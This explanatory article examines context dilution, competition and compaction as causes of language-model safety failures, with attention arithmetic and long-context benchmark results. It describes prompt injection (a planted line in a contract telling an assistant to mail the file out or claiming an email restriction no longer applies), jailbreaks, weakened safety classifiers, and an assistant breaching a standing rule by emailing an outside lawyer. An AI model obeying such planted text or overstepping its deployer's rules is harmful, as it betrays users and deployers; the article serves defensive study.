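# Context dilution and distraction as a cause of safety failures in language models

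## What does it mean to say that safety failures come from dilution?

Context dilution is a proposed explanation for safety failures in large language models. Developers train these models to decline dangerous requests and to follow the rules of whoever deploys them. Yet a model that behaves safely when its input is short may behave unsafely when the relevant part is surrounded by a lot of other text. According to the dilution account, the text that should trigger safe behaviour loses influence as other text accumulates around it.

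*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes a company that gives its AI assistant one standing rule, which is never to send email to anyone outside the company. An employee asks the assistant to forward a draft contract to an outside lawyer, and the assistant declines and routes the message internally instead. It then opens files and reads a long thread of messages. When the employee repeats the request, the assistant emails the contract to the lawyer. Nobody has changed the model or the request, so the cause is probably something that happened to the rule. The rule may be buried under other text, contradicted by a newer line, or missing altogether, and only the first of these is dilution in the strict sense.

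### Tokens, context and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces its next token. For the email assistant, this includes the rule, the conversation so far, every document the assistant has opened and whatever its tools have returned, such as the contents of an inbox. The context usually begins with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the developer that users do not normally see. Labels mark where each message came from. OpenAI, for instance, distinguishes system, developer, user, assistant and tool messages. The labels are also tokens, so the model has to learn in training how much authority each one carries.

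The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. At the start of 2023 it was about 4,000 tokens, the size of a long essay. By April 2024 some models accepted a million or more, which Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) equates to several long novels. Agents, which are models that use tools in a loop, use this space as they work, because each file they open or search they run adds text for the next step. The dozen-word email rule may end up in a context with several hundred thousand other words.

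Attention is the operation through which earlier tokens affect the next one. It runs in many parallel units called heads. Each head scores the earlier tokens for relevance to the current position, uses a formula called softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends information from the tokens in proportion to those weights. The attention share of a passage is the fraction of a head's total weight that falls on it. If a head puts a fifth of its weight on the email rule, the rule's share in that head is 20%. Since the total is fixed, any weight that other text gains is lost elsewhere, and some of it may come from the rule. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this as an "attention budget" that every new token depletes by some amount.

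A rule that receives a low share of attention may still govern the answer, because attention heads do different jobs. Most heads can give the rule almost no weight as long as the few that pick up instructions keep drawing on it. A high share does not guarantee that the model will follow the rule, since attention only determines where information comes from, not what the rest of the model does with it.

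### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which teaches it language and a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous. They then train it further on conversations, rewarding the answers they want, including refusals of harmful requests. The effect of all this training is stored in the model's weights, the internal numbers that stay fixed once training ends. (These differ from attention weights, which the model computes afresh for each token.) A request for help with a bomb can therefore trigger a refusal even when the context contains no rule about bombs.

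The email rule is different because it exists only in the context. Writing to a lawyer is not wrong in itself, so a model could not learn from general training that this particular company forbids it, though training can give the model a general disposition to follow such rules. Chen calls these rules soft organizational policies and contrasts them with hard safety norms, such as refusing to disclose personal data, which a model often upholds without any instruction.

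Developers also have to decide whose instructions take priority. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how OpenAI's public description of intended model behaviour does this. A "chain of command" gives each instruction a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when instructions conflict. A small set of hard rules binds everybody, but developers and users can override the much larger set of defaults. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that models do not yet fully behave as intended. Training can never cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, which shows when circumstances change. Both problems could plausibly arise in very long contexts because, as Anthropic points out, short sequences are typically more common in training data than long ones.

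For these reasons developers do not rely on refusal training alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes defence-in-depth, a strategy in which several safeguards limit the damage when any one of them fails. Some safeguards filter a model's inputs and outputs, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* notes. These filters are often safety classifiers (also called guardrails), separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. But a classifier built on a language model has its own context and attention heads. If long inputs weaken refusals by dilution, they could weaken the classifier in the same way, and both safeguards would then fail together.

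### Three families of failure and their cues

The dilution account concerns a safety cue, the part of the context that should trigger safe behaviour. The cue depends on the kind of failure.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The user is the adversary, and the cue for refusal is the harmful request itself. Jailbreaks are hard to explain by lost influence alone, because if the request had no influence, the model would neither refuse nor answer it, but would write about something else. The dilution account has to hold that the request loses its influence on refusal but keeps its influence on the answer. That is possible, since different attention heads may serve the two purposes, but it is an additional claim that needs its own evidence.

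In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model processes, and the model follows them instead of doing its real task. The attacker might be the author of a web page or an incoming email, and the victim is the user. The cue is the user's real task. Suppose the employee asks for a summary of a supplier's contract, and the contract contains an instruction to mail the file elsewhere. A safe assistant would stick to the summary. The attack can work without a long context, since the contract may be a single page.

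In long-context misbehaviour, the model stops following a standing rule over a long conversation or task. The rule is the cue, and no adversary is needed. The email assistant is one example. Another comes from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), in which a user asks an agent to go through an inbox and suggest deletions, but to delete nothing until told to. The user gives this brief instruction at the start, and the agent then reads a great many emails before it matters.

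The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec divides the sources of risk along similar lines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists them as harmful instructions from users or developers, manipulation by third parties, and failures that originate with the model. Long-context misbehaviour fits these categories only loosely, because when a rule goes missing during a long task, the fault may lie with the software that decides what text the model reads.

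### One rule, three ways to lose it

Dilution is the loss of influence that occurs when a cue makes up a much smaller share of the context. After the assistant has read forty contracts and a long correspondence, the email rule is still in its context, word for word. All the added text is neutral filler, which neither resembles nor contradicts the rule. But a twelve-word rule makes up 10% of a 120-word context and only 0.01% of a 120,000-word one.

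However, the rule's share of the text is not the same as its share of attention. A head that reliably picks out instructions could keep a fifth of its weight on those twelve words in both contexts. Most of the dispute about dilution is over whether real heads do this, which is an empirical question. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) also distinguishes "proportional dilution" from the effect of absolute length. If the email rule were repeated ten thousand times, it would fill all 120,000 words. The context would be as long as before, but the rule would no longer be diluted. If the assistant still went wrong, the cause would be length itself, for instance because the model processes very long text poorly.

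Competition is the loss of a cue's influence because particular other text attracts the attention the cue would have had. It can occur in a context of any size. For example, a context might contain only the rule, the employee's request and one short document with a planted line saying that the restriction on outside email no longer applies. An honest mistake, such as including an old handbook page that permits correspondence with outside counsel, could do the same damage. Both the planted line and the old page are competing text, which resembles, contradicts or rivals the cue. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, explains why the arithmetic of attention makes competition different from length. A handful of near-copies with high scores can halve the weight that the relevant text receives, while a thousand tokens with low scores reduce it only slightly.

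A planted line can override a rule without competing with it in this sense. The assistant might attend fully to both but wrongly treat the planted line as a genuine update from its employer. That would be a mistake about authority rather than a loss of attention to the rule. From the outside the two cases look identical, because the contract goes to the lawyer in both.

In Chen's story, the old rule is deleted rather than diluted. Agents that run for a long time outgrow their context windows, so developers usually rely on compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a short summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, then continues from that summary and the five most recently opened files. The email assistant's summary might likewise record the state of the contract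 and the lawyer's address, but because it is short, it omits an old rule that has no bearing on the current step. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance becomes clear only later.

Safety rules are easy to lose in this way. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) points out that a summariser which treats all sentences alike has no way to identify safety rules, so it condenses them along with everything else. Once a summary omits a rule, later summaries built on it lack the rule too. The agent cannot always work out the missing rule. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) distinguishes requirements on the finished product, which an agent can recover by looking at its own work, from rules about conduct, which it cannot. For example, a folder of emails to colleagues does not show that emails to outsiders are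 forbidden. Some agent software guarantees to preserve the system prompt through compaction, but that guarantee does not cover the rule in Chen's scenario, which came from a policy document or a saved memory.

Deletion differs from dilution, even when a diluted rule's share of attention falls to zero. A change in the model's attention could restore the influence of a diluted rule, because the rule is still in the context, but it can't bring back a deleted one. Compaction is also distinct from deletion. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates summaries that keep the original limits on an agent's authority from summaries that omit them, and only an omission is deletion.

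### A weak hypothesis and a strong one

The claim that safety failures come from dilution has a weak form and a strong form, and people often wrongly treat evidence for the weak form as evidence for both.

The weak hypothesis is that more surrounding text makes safety worse. It concerns only a model's inputs and outputs. To test it, researchers keep the harmful request or the rule the same, add text, and count how often the model misbehaves. A positive result would not establish the cause. For example, a long input might contain many examples of bad behaviour that the model imitates, which is a different process from a cue losing influence on the model.

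The strong hypothesis names the cause. It holds that one mechanism, the shrinking attention share of the safety cue, explains jailbreaks, prompt injection and long-context misbehaviour alike. Dilution and competition both fit under it, as two routes to a smaller share. Deletion fits only in the trivial sense that absent text receives no attention, and counting such cases as support would make the hypothesis very cheap to confirm. The strong form also takes on commitments that the weak form avoids:

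- The cue's share should be lower when the model fails than when it behaves safely, and should predict failure better than the length of the context does.
- Raising the share, with every word of the context left as it was, should bring safe behaviour back.
- Both should hold in all three families, with a different cue in each.

Neither hypothesis implies the other. Long inputs could damage safety for reasons unrelated to attention share. Attention share could also determine every failure while neutral filler did no harm, if rival text were the only kind that drew attention away from the cue. The strong hypothesis could also hold for one family of failures and not the others. It seems to fit prompt injection best, since a rival instruction is present by definition. Jailbreaks seem harder to explain this way, because the model has to keep reading the request in order to answer it.

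### Why the difference matters in practice

If the email assistant wrote to the lawyer because of dilution, an engineer should shorten the context or sharpen the model's attention. Anthropic recommends looking for the smallest set of informative tokens that will produce the desired behaviour, and suggests giving parts of a large job to sub-agents that start with clean contexts and report back briefly. For safety classifiers, Chen and colleagues propose either splitting a long input into chunks, so that a harmful passage makes up a larger share of its chunk, or sharpening the attention of the heads that find such passages.

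Cutting the context at random does little against competition, because the planted line may remain. Liu argues for resolving contradictions and removing duplicates before the text reaches the model, and ranks this above shortening the context. In the email case, that means finding and removing the outdated handbook page or the planted sentence, even if the context is already short.

When a safety failure comes from deletion, the remedy is to preserve the rule. Chen's method in *Governance Decay*, constraint pinning, stores rules apart from the rest of the history, exempts them from compaction and reinserts them word for word after each summary. Pinning restores the email rule to the model's context but doesn't remove any planted line.

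The remedies can also conflict. Compaction is a standard way to shorten a context, so an engineer who uses it to reduce dilution may delete a safety rule. More refusal training, the most familiar response to unsafe behaviour, would not help the email assistant much either. It could make the assistant refuse to send more emails in general, including messages to colleagues, but once the rule has left the context, the assistant no longer has the information that this company forbids outside email.

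## How does attention spread out as the context grows?

Whether the email rule keeps its influence while the assistant reads depends partly on how each attention head calculates its attention weights. Some short algebra shows how much attention a cue loses to long filler and to rival text, and why correcting for one may not help with the other.

### From scores to attention share

To help choose the next token, an attention head computes a query, which is a list of numbers derived from the current position. It also computes two lists for every token in the context, a key and a value. The head scores each token by multiplying the query by the token's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products (most models also divide by a constant). The score is high when the token matches what the head learned in training to pick out. The value is the information the token contributes if it receives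 weight.

Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the safety cue is a single token with score `s*`, and the other tokens have scores `s_j`, its attention share is

`exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + the sum of exp(s_j) over all other tokens)`

For a cue of several tokens, such as the email rule, the numerator is the sum of the exponentials of its tokens' scores. Added text contributes only to the denominator. Since an exponential is never zero, each new token reduces the cue's share of attention unless the cue's own scores rise.

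Suppose the cue scores 8 and every filler token scores 0. Because exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(0) is 1, the cue gets as much weight as about 2,981 filler tokens. Its share of attention is about 0.75 among 1,000 filler tokens and 0.085 among 32,000. Adding three rival tokens that also score 8 to the original 1,000 filler tokens cuts the share to 0.23. It would take about 8,900 more filler tokens to lower it that much. Liu found that in small open models, too, rival statements hurt retrieval far more than neutral text did.

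Real filler tokens would not all score 0. If their scores followed a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, a few would score high by chance, and the exponential would magnify their weight. A filler token would then carry, on average, as much weight as 7.4 tokens that score 0, and the cue's share among 1,000 filler tokens would be about 0.29. Among 32,000, the highest-scoring filler token would typically reach about 8, the same score as the cue. A long enough context can therefore contain filler that matches the cue by chance, which makes dilution and competition harder to separate than their definitions suggest.

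### Why the score gap must grow with length

The same formula gives the gap between cue and filler that a head needs in order to hold a given share. With a gap g and n filler tokens, the share is c = exp(g) / (exp(g) + n). Solving for g gives

`g = ln(n × c / (1 − c))`

For the relevant token to keep a 0.75 share of attention, its score must exceed the filler tokens' scores by 8.0 with 1,000 filler tokens, 11.5 with 32,000 and 14.9 with a million. Each doubling of the filler adds 0.69 to the required gap, so the gap grows with the logarithm of the number of filler tokens. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the same requirement in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* and call the failure to meet it "score dilution".

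The required gap grows slowly, since a context a thousand times longer needs a gap less than twice as large. However, the ordinary attention formula does not widen the gap as the context grows. The model's weights are fixed, so a head that learned a gap of 8 on short texts may have the same gap on long ones.

Bansal and colleagues also show that if m other tokens score within a distance d of the cue, the cue's share of attention is at most 1 / (1 + m × exp(−d)). If three other tokens tie exactly with the cue, its share is at most a quarter, however short the context is and however high all four tokens score. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) treats the difference between the highest and second-highest scores as limiting accuracy separately from the spreading caused by softmax.

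A model can't always make up for a low share of attention by reasoning in writing before it answers, because the tokens it writes rely on the same attention mechanism. Bansal and colleagues prove that each of these tokens can carry information from the cue only in proportion to the weight it gave the cue. In their tests on Qwen3 models, such reasoning helped in shorter contexts, but its benefit faded in longer ones. It could still get the model to follow the email rule if one written token attended strongly to the rule, for instance if the model restated the rule just before acting.

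### The dispersion lemma

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues prove a more general result in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2025). If all the scores in a head lie between a fixed minimum and maximum, every token's weight lies between exp(−spread)/n and exp(spread)/n, where the spread is the maximum minus the minimum and n is now the total number of tokens. As n grows, both limits shrink towards zero, so even the most relevant token eventually loses nearly all its weight. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion.

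In the proof, the numerator of a token's softmax fraction is at most the exponential of the maximum score. The denominator has n terms, each at least the exponential of the minimum score. Dividing one by the other gives the upper limit, and swapping maximum and minimum gives the lower limit. The full lemma also includes a temperature, a positive number that divides all the scores before softmax. Lowering the temperature sharpens the weights, but at any fixed temperature, attention still disperses as n grows.

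A language model's design keeps its attention scores bounded. The model's vocabulary is finite, so its inputs come from a bounded region. Each layer either applies a continuous function to a token or takes a weighted average of tokens, and neither can push the numbers beyond a fixed range, however many tokens there are. Queries and keys therefore stay bounded, and so do the scores computed from their products. The theorem assumes that heads attend to the whole context. *SEMA* (Tran, Xue and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem from softmax to a wide class of attention formulas that divide positive scores by their total.

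They also show that one token can keep most of the weight if scores can fall without limit. For example, if the j-th token scores ln(1/j²), the first token's share never drops below about 61%, however long the context grows. Some models come close to this by subtracting a penalty that grows with a token's distance from the current position. That keeps attention on recent text, but would reduce attention to a rule stated at the start of a long session.

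How soon dispersion matters depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 2B model on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found an average spread of 5.69 across its heads. At that spread, no single token could hold more than about 7% of a head's weight. At the widest spread they found, 14.78, one token could in principle hold half the weight among 2.6 million. The lemma therefore severely limits an average head but has almost no effect on the most selective at today's context lengths. Both calculations are best cases, since they assume that every other token has the minimum score.

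Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one attention head to pick the largest item from sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, but 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Lowering the temperature when attention was diffuse raised the last two figures to 57.7% and 14.0%. They did not set the temperature to zero, which would give all the weight to the top-scoring token, because in large sets that token was often wrong.

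### Why trained models can escape the simple picture

Not every head needs a wide gap. Earlier research found that a small group of retrieval heads does most of the work of fetching information from long contexts, as Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*

Specialised heads have limits too. Gollapudi and colleagues trained a small model to identify which of the thousands of documents in its context answers a question. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in a key layer ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, but the heads' combined scores did so for only 6%. With 10,000 documents, at least one head ranked the right document first for only 8% of questions. Even a correct ranking may not be enough, because later layers receive a blend of values weighted by attention rather than the ranking itself.

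Layers can also divide the work. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes small models in which the first layer narrows down the candidates, so the second has fewer tokens to choose from. Something similar could happen in a language model if early layers marked certain tokens as instructions.

Local attention avoids dispersion by restricting each position to a fixed-size window. Tran and colleagues show that the softmax denominator then has the same number of terms however long the context becomes. But a local head cannot attend to a rule outside its window. The model needs another way to access distant text, and if it uses ordinary global attention, dispersion applies there.

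An attention sink is a token (often the first in the context) or an empty slot that absorbs weight a head would otherwise spread over irrelevant text. Adding a sink with a score of 10 to the worked example lowers the cue's share from 0.75 to 0.11 with 1,000 filler tokens. Increasing the filler to 32,000 tokens then only roughly halves the share, to 0.05, whereas without the sink it falls almost ninefold. If the sink is an empty slot, it adds nothing to the head's output, so the cue may still make up most of that output. A low attention share is therefore weak evidence of dilution unless researchers account for the sink.

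### Scaling the scores with length

Since the required gap grows with log n, an obvious correction is to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows at the same rate. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) multiplies them by s × log n, where s is a number that each head learns. A cue that leads by more than 1/s then keeps its weight at any length. Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested whether they could recall a seven-digit number from a longer text. The ordinary model failed beyond short contexts, while the modified one still succeeded at about ten times the training length. Replacing softmax after training helped much less than training with the new formula from the start.

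The best rate of scaling is less certain. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove that it depends on how many tokens score close to the top. In the worked example with 32,000 filler tokens, multiplying the scores by 1.3 would restore the cue's share to one half. If three rivals scored 7.9, just below the cue, the factor would have to be 11. They also found that Qwen-7B-Chat predicted text best beyond its training length when the multiplier grew roughly as the square of log n or slightly faster. When they repeated Nakanishi's experiment on another small model, the learned multipliers grew more like the square root of log n. These two results suggest that no single rule suits all models. The released Qwen model already included a log n correction, so not every model in use has the plain softmax that the lemma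 assumes.

### Giving irrelevant tokens no weight at all

Entmax replaces the exponential with a formula that gives every token below a cut-off a weight of exactly zero, so any number of these tokens can be added without reducing the cue's weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses a version in which, if one token has the top score, any token that scores at least 2 lower gets zero weight. The gap the cue needs therefore no longer depends on the length of the context.

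The following table applies the three formulas to a cue that scores 8 among filler that scores 0. The length-scaled version is set to match ordinary softmax at 1,000 tokens.

| Context around the cue | Softmax | Length-scaled softmax | Entmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 filler tokens | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 32,000 filler tokens | 0.085 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 32,000 filler tokens and three rivals that score 8 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
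| 32,000 filler tokens and one rival that scores 11 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |

Both alternatives solve the problem of filler in this example. Neither can separate a cue from rivals with the same score, and both give the cue even less attention when a rival scores higher. The zero in the last row is a particular safety concern because a planted line that outscored the email rule by enough would leave the rule with no attention in that head, even though the rule would still be in the context.

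Vasylenko and colleagues compared the formulas in two sets of models. They trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, then tested whether the models could retrieve a planted item (a "needle") from longer texts. They also trained much smaller models to recall paired items or copy a sequence, using training sequences of 64 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent at the longest length tested for each task.

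| Formula | Simple needle, 16,000 tokens | Harder needle, 8,000 tokens | Paired recall, 1,024 times training length | Copying, 64 times training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 85.5 |
| Length-scaled softmax | 75.2 | 14.8 | 26.7 | 95.8 |
| Entmax | 1.2 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Entmax with learned length scaling | 97.4 | 25.4 | 95.3 | 86.6 |

Entmax alone did poorly, despite its perfect score against uniform filler. Vasylenko and colleagues point out that the range of scores tends to widen as a context grows, so a fixed cut-off can become too strict and discard relevant tokens. Their learned scaling adjusts for this in each head. Even then, the best model failed the harder needle test about three times in four.

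A simpler way to get zeros is to keep only the k highest-scoring tokens and apply softmax to those. *DashAttention* (2026) includes a short proof that the resulting attention does not disperse, since k stays the same as the context grows. But a cue outside the top k gets no attention. When Vasylenko and colleagues kept the top 32 tokens, accuracy on paired recall fell to 6.2% at four times the training length, while ordinary softmax still scored 100%.

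Differential attention computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts one from the other to try to cancel the weight on irrelevant text. Veličković and colleagues doubt that this avoids dispersion, because both sets may have dispersed before the subtraction. Tran and colleagues confirm that the resulting weights still shrink in proportion to 1/n. Even so, the subtraction could help the cue stand out, because it can push the weight on filler to zero or below.

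Scaling is more practical than replacing softmax. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, uses scaling because the replacements need special code that is incompatible with FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention.

### Evidence at a million tokens

Gollapudi and colleagues tested their document-finding model with 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the scale of today's largest contexts. The unmodified model named the right document for 0.2% of web-search questions. A learned sink raised this to 2.5%, and length-scaled softmax to roughly 17%. Letting the later layers attend only to the 256 documents that scored highest partway through the model gave 18.8%, and combining this with scaling gave about 20%. A conventional search system built on the same base model also scored about 20%.

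These changes altered only how the model distributed attention, so the recovery is good evidence that lost attention share had caused much of the failure. However, this evidence comes only from retrieval in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The scaling also only partly fixed the problem, since it raised the right document's share of attention in the key layer about tenfold, but only to 1.9%.

The added text also included misleading documents. For each question, the researchers had chosen 24 documents that looked relevant but were not. The smallest collection, of 500 documents, typically contained none of a question's 24, while the largest contained all of them. The right document's score also fell as the collection grew, which the simple picture does not predict. *SharpDraft* (2026), a study of faster text generation, likewise separates the effect of having more keys from changes in the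 contrast between the top scores and the rest. Length scaling is designed to address the first effect, but it works by magnifying the contrast, so it cannot help if the contrast disappears.

Bansal and colleagues try to increase the contrast directly. Before the model answers, they briefly train the weights that produce its queries, using passages from the context, and leave the keys and values unchanged. This raised the average scores of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-context benchmarks. Unlike scaling, this training can change which token scores highest, so it might in principle raise a cue's score above those of competing tokens. But the model is trained to predict the text of the context, and that objective doesn't favour a safety rule over a planted line that contradicts it.

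## Is it length or competing text that makes models lose information?

The softmax arithmetic predicts that a few rival tokens can do as much damage as thousands of neutral ones. Experiments on ordinary tasks, such as answering questions or solving arithmetic problems, mostly support this prediction. But long stretches of neutral text can also do harm, especially when a task requires more than looking up a single fact.

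### From irrelevant sentences to context rot

Researchers were concerned about distraction before models had long contexts. A 2023 study found that adding one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems made models solve fewer of them. Another study that year described the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use facts near the start or end of a context better than facts in the middle. The usual long-context test at the time asked models to find a single fact, the "needle", in a long text, and models soon scored almost perfectly. But Liu recounts that the question often shared words with the needle, and that when a later benchmark, NoLiMa, removed this overlap, accuracy fell faster as the context grew.

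In 2025 Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. The models became less reliable as the input grew, a decline now known as context rot. Liu objects that such studies changed length and content together, so their results don't show which one caused the decline.

The best models of 2026 do far better on tests of this kind. In OpenAI's MRCR v2 test, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. The test therefore combines length with competing text. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in March 2026, at or near a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 96.3% for the new model between 512,000 and a million tokens, against 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.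 Progress has not been steady, though, and *Opus 4.7 Part 2* notes that Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 59.2% at 256,000 tokens, down from 91.9%.

The programmer Simon Willison said that OpenAI may have beaten one of the lasting problems of long contexts. He may be right about finding text, but using it is harder. In the GraphWalks test, a model must trace connections through a long list of links between nodes with random-looking names. On the main task, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to Agentpedia. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 gives only one long-context result, from a test in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation. The model passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, in runs of up to a million tokens. Without a short version of the same tasks for comparison, we can't tell how much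 the length affected the score.

### The case for length

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove the need to search for information. They put everything the model needed at the start of the context and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays by the investor Paul Graham. They took problems from standard tests of arithmetic (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval), and added a very simple task, summing three of fifty listed numbers. In separate runs, they asked the model to repeat the problem word for word and counted any error as a failure.

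With long inputs, the models could often repeat a problem they could no longer solve. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as in short contexts, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Across the tests, performance fell by 13.9% to 85%. Much of the drop came within the first 7,000 tokens, well inside the context limits developers advertise.

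Du and colleagues then made the filler as bland as they could. With 30,000 blank spaces in place of the essays, the two open models they tested, Llama and Mistral, still lost at least 7% on every task. Moving the information next to the question, with all the spaces in front, did not solve the problem either, as Llama lost up to 20% and Mistral up to 17%. Larger commercial models held up better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 summed the numbers perfectly at every length, and Gemini did better on GSM8K with the spaces than without them. (The figures for Claude are hard to use, because two different tasks have identical rows of results.)

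Finally, they masked the filler so that attention heads could give it no weight. The model could then read only the short problem and the question, which were still far apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy was still 7.9 to 50 points lower than in the short context. Masked text cannot dilute attention, so if the result is sound, length does some harm that a shrinking attention share does not explain.

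The phrase "perfect retrieval" is slightly too strong, however, because the model recited the problem in one run and solved it in another. A model that can repeat a passage on request may still draw on it too weakly while working out an answer. Dilution could therefore explain the losses with essays and spaces, but not the losses with masking.

### The case for competition

Liu used a much simpler task. Each context contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends with a question about that code. The rest is either neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing text (sentences in the same form that give codes for randomly chosen nouns). The total length and the position of the key sentence are the same in both versions. Liu ran 126,473 trials on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

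Neutral text barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of questions correctly at every length up to 32,000 tokens, and three of the other four models did about as well up to 4,000. The fifth model, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% at 2,048. Competing text reduced Qwen's accuracy to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens and above. In the median trial at 32,000 tokens, neutral numbers lowered the probability of the right answer by less than 1%, while competing statements divided it by more than 100.

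Contradictions caused nearly all the loss of accuracy. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, sentences about other nouns made very little difference. Accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 when the context gave only one code for the river, and 0.25 to 0.52 when it gave at least one other code.

Those last figures may not show that the models lost information, because nothing marks the original sentence as the true one. The rivals have the same wording, and the original can come before or after them. If a context gives two codes for the river, even a perfect reader has to guess and will be right half the time. Contexts of 2,048 tokens contained 3.2 rival codes on average, so guessing would be right about one time in four. The models' accuracy was not far from that. They may have read every code and had no basis for choosing.

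Liu also measured attention share directly, using the eight heads in each model that attended most to the key sentence when it stood alone. Their average share fell from 0.51–0.77 in the short context to 0.17–0.31 amid competing text. Qwen2.5-1.5B's errors rose steeply only once the share fell below about 0.35. The logarithm of attention share explained 35% to 58% of the variance in how much probability the right answer lost, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%.

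As the dilution account predicts, attention share was a better guide to failure than length. But the main comparison covered only 512 to 2,048 tokens, so any effect of length would have been hard to detect, though the gap was similar on two models between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. In contexts without a rival code, attention share explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, so it mostly tracked the effect of contradictions. Liu recorded attention without changing it, so the study cannot show that the lost share caused the errors. A model might attend less to the original code because it had already settled on a rival. All these measurements come from one artificial task and models far smaller than those in commercial use.

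### The dispute over masking

If neutral text is harmless, the masking result needs another explanation. Liu proposes that masking itself does damage. A model uses the position of each token, and masking hides the filler without renumbering the tokens that follow it. The model might therefore receive a problem that ends at position 200 and a question that begins at position 30,200, with nothing in between. It would never have been trained on such a gap.

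Liu first repeated the masking test on 1,000 MMLU questions, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and found a similar loss of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. The code task then provided a control that MMLU had lacked. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of filler, with 32,000 tokens of neutral text in view, but only 48% to 54% of the time when the same text was masked. Since the visible text did so little harm, length alone can't explain the drop under masking.

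The original results contain a hint of the same problem. Llama lost 50 points on programming tasks when the filler was masked, but only 19.4 when the filler was visible spaces. If masking only removed distraction, it should have done no more harm than the spaces. Du and colleagues relate their findings to earlier work on position biases that models learn in training.

This does not rule out an effect of length. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text and 53.9% with that text masked. It scored 36.0% when the filler was blank spaces, which were visible but contained no competing text. Liu accepts that some forms of length hurt reasoning. But thousands of spaces in a row are unusual input, so unfamiliarity could be the cause here too.

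The results with essays are harder to explain away. Llama-3.1-8B lost much of its MMLU accuracy when the problems were placed among essays, even though these were ordinary, visible prose unrelated to the problems. Liu tested visible neutral text on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens, so the two studies don't contradict each other on this point. Neutral text may barely affect a model's ability to look up a code but reduce its ability to work out an answer much more.

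### Questions with a definite answer

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, tested this more directly. They kept all the filler visible, and each question had one right answer, in a passage placed among others. The filler was a repeated sentence about green grass and blue sky, random Wikipedia passages, or "hard distractors", which are Wikipedia passages on the question's topic that do not contain the answer. The table shows percent accuracy without hard distractors as the context grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

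| Model and questions | Repeated sentence | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, single facts (Natural Questions) | 89.0 → 87.0 | 88.5 → 82.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, combined facts (HotpotQA) | 86.5 → 70.0 | 80.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single facts | 84.5 → 68.0 | 78.5 → 44.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, single facts | 76.0 → 55.5 | 75.0 → 30.5 |

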